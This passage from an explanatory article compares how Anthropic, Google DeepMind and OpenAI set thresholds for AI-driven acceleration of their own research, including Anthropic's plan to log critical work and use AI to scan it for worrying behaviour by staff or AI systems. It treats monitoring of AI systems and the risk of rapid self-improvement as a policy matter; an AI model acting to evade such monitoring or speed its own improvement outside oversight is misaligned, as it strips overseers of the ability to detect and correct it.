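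Escalating on an expectation is sensible when the indicators lag behind the research. But Mowshowitz points out that forecasters had predicted AI acceleration badly. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Both forecasts erred toward missing a real change.

The response to crossing the threshold was mild. Under its policy, Anthropic plans to record critical AI development work and use AI to search the records for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or AI systems. It also plans more security research and systematic tests of whether its models have the intended values. Anthropic recommends stricter measures for the industry as a whole but says it can't commit to following them on its own.

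In Shiryaev's terms, the penalty for a false alarm was therefore low, so the threshold for escalating should have been low too. Better records and more testing would do little harm if the pace turned out to be 1.6 times normal. Requiring confidence in a full doubling makes more sense before a mandatory wait or a halt, but this threshold triggers neither.

### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

By contrast, Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress in October 2026, according to Decrypt, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more compute and organisational investment.

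Google DeepMind is a useful comparison with Anthropic because both companies used AI heavily for coding and both had a model that scored above trend. If using AI for coding were enough to double the pace, Google DeepMind should have shown some of the same acceleration. Either Anthropic was using AI much more effectively, or something else explained much of its gain. The comparison can't settle which, because each company uses its own index and controls what it publishes.

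Google DeepMind's position also became less clear. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive there, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International. The remark could reflect progress since the October report or a looser use of the term, which he took to mean AI helping to build its successors. AI can be a major factor in a company's progress without making that progress faster than before, for instance if new ideas are also getting harder to find.

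OpenAI has set a much higher threshold. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to Anthropic's policy, classes self-improvement as critical if a model is a superhuman research scientist, or if a generation's worth of model improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and that pace lasts several months. A lower threshold in the framework depends on how much a model helps each researcher, not on the pace of progress.

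The requirement that the speed-up last protects OpenAI against mistaking one exceptional model for an acceleration. Anthropic's policy is meant to prevent the same mistake by having the company judge whether the trend will continue, which allows an earlier alarm but relies on a forecast. OpenAI's rule has a built-in delay. At five times the 2024 pace, three months of confirmation would bring 15 months' worth of progress. If the danger point were 24 months away at the 2024 pace, as in the earlier examples, less than two months would remain for the response.
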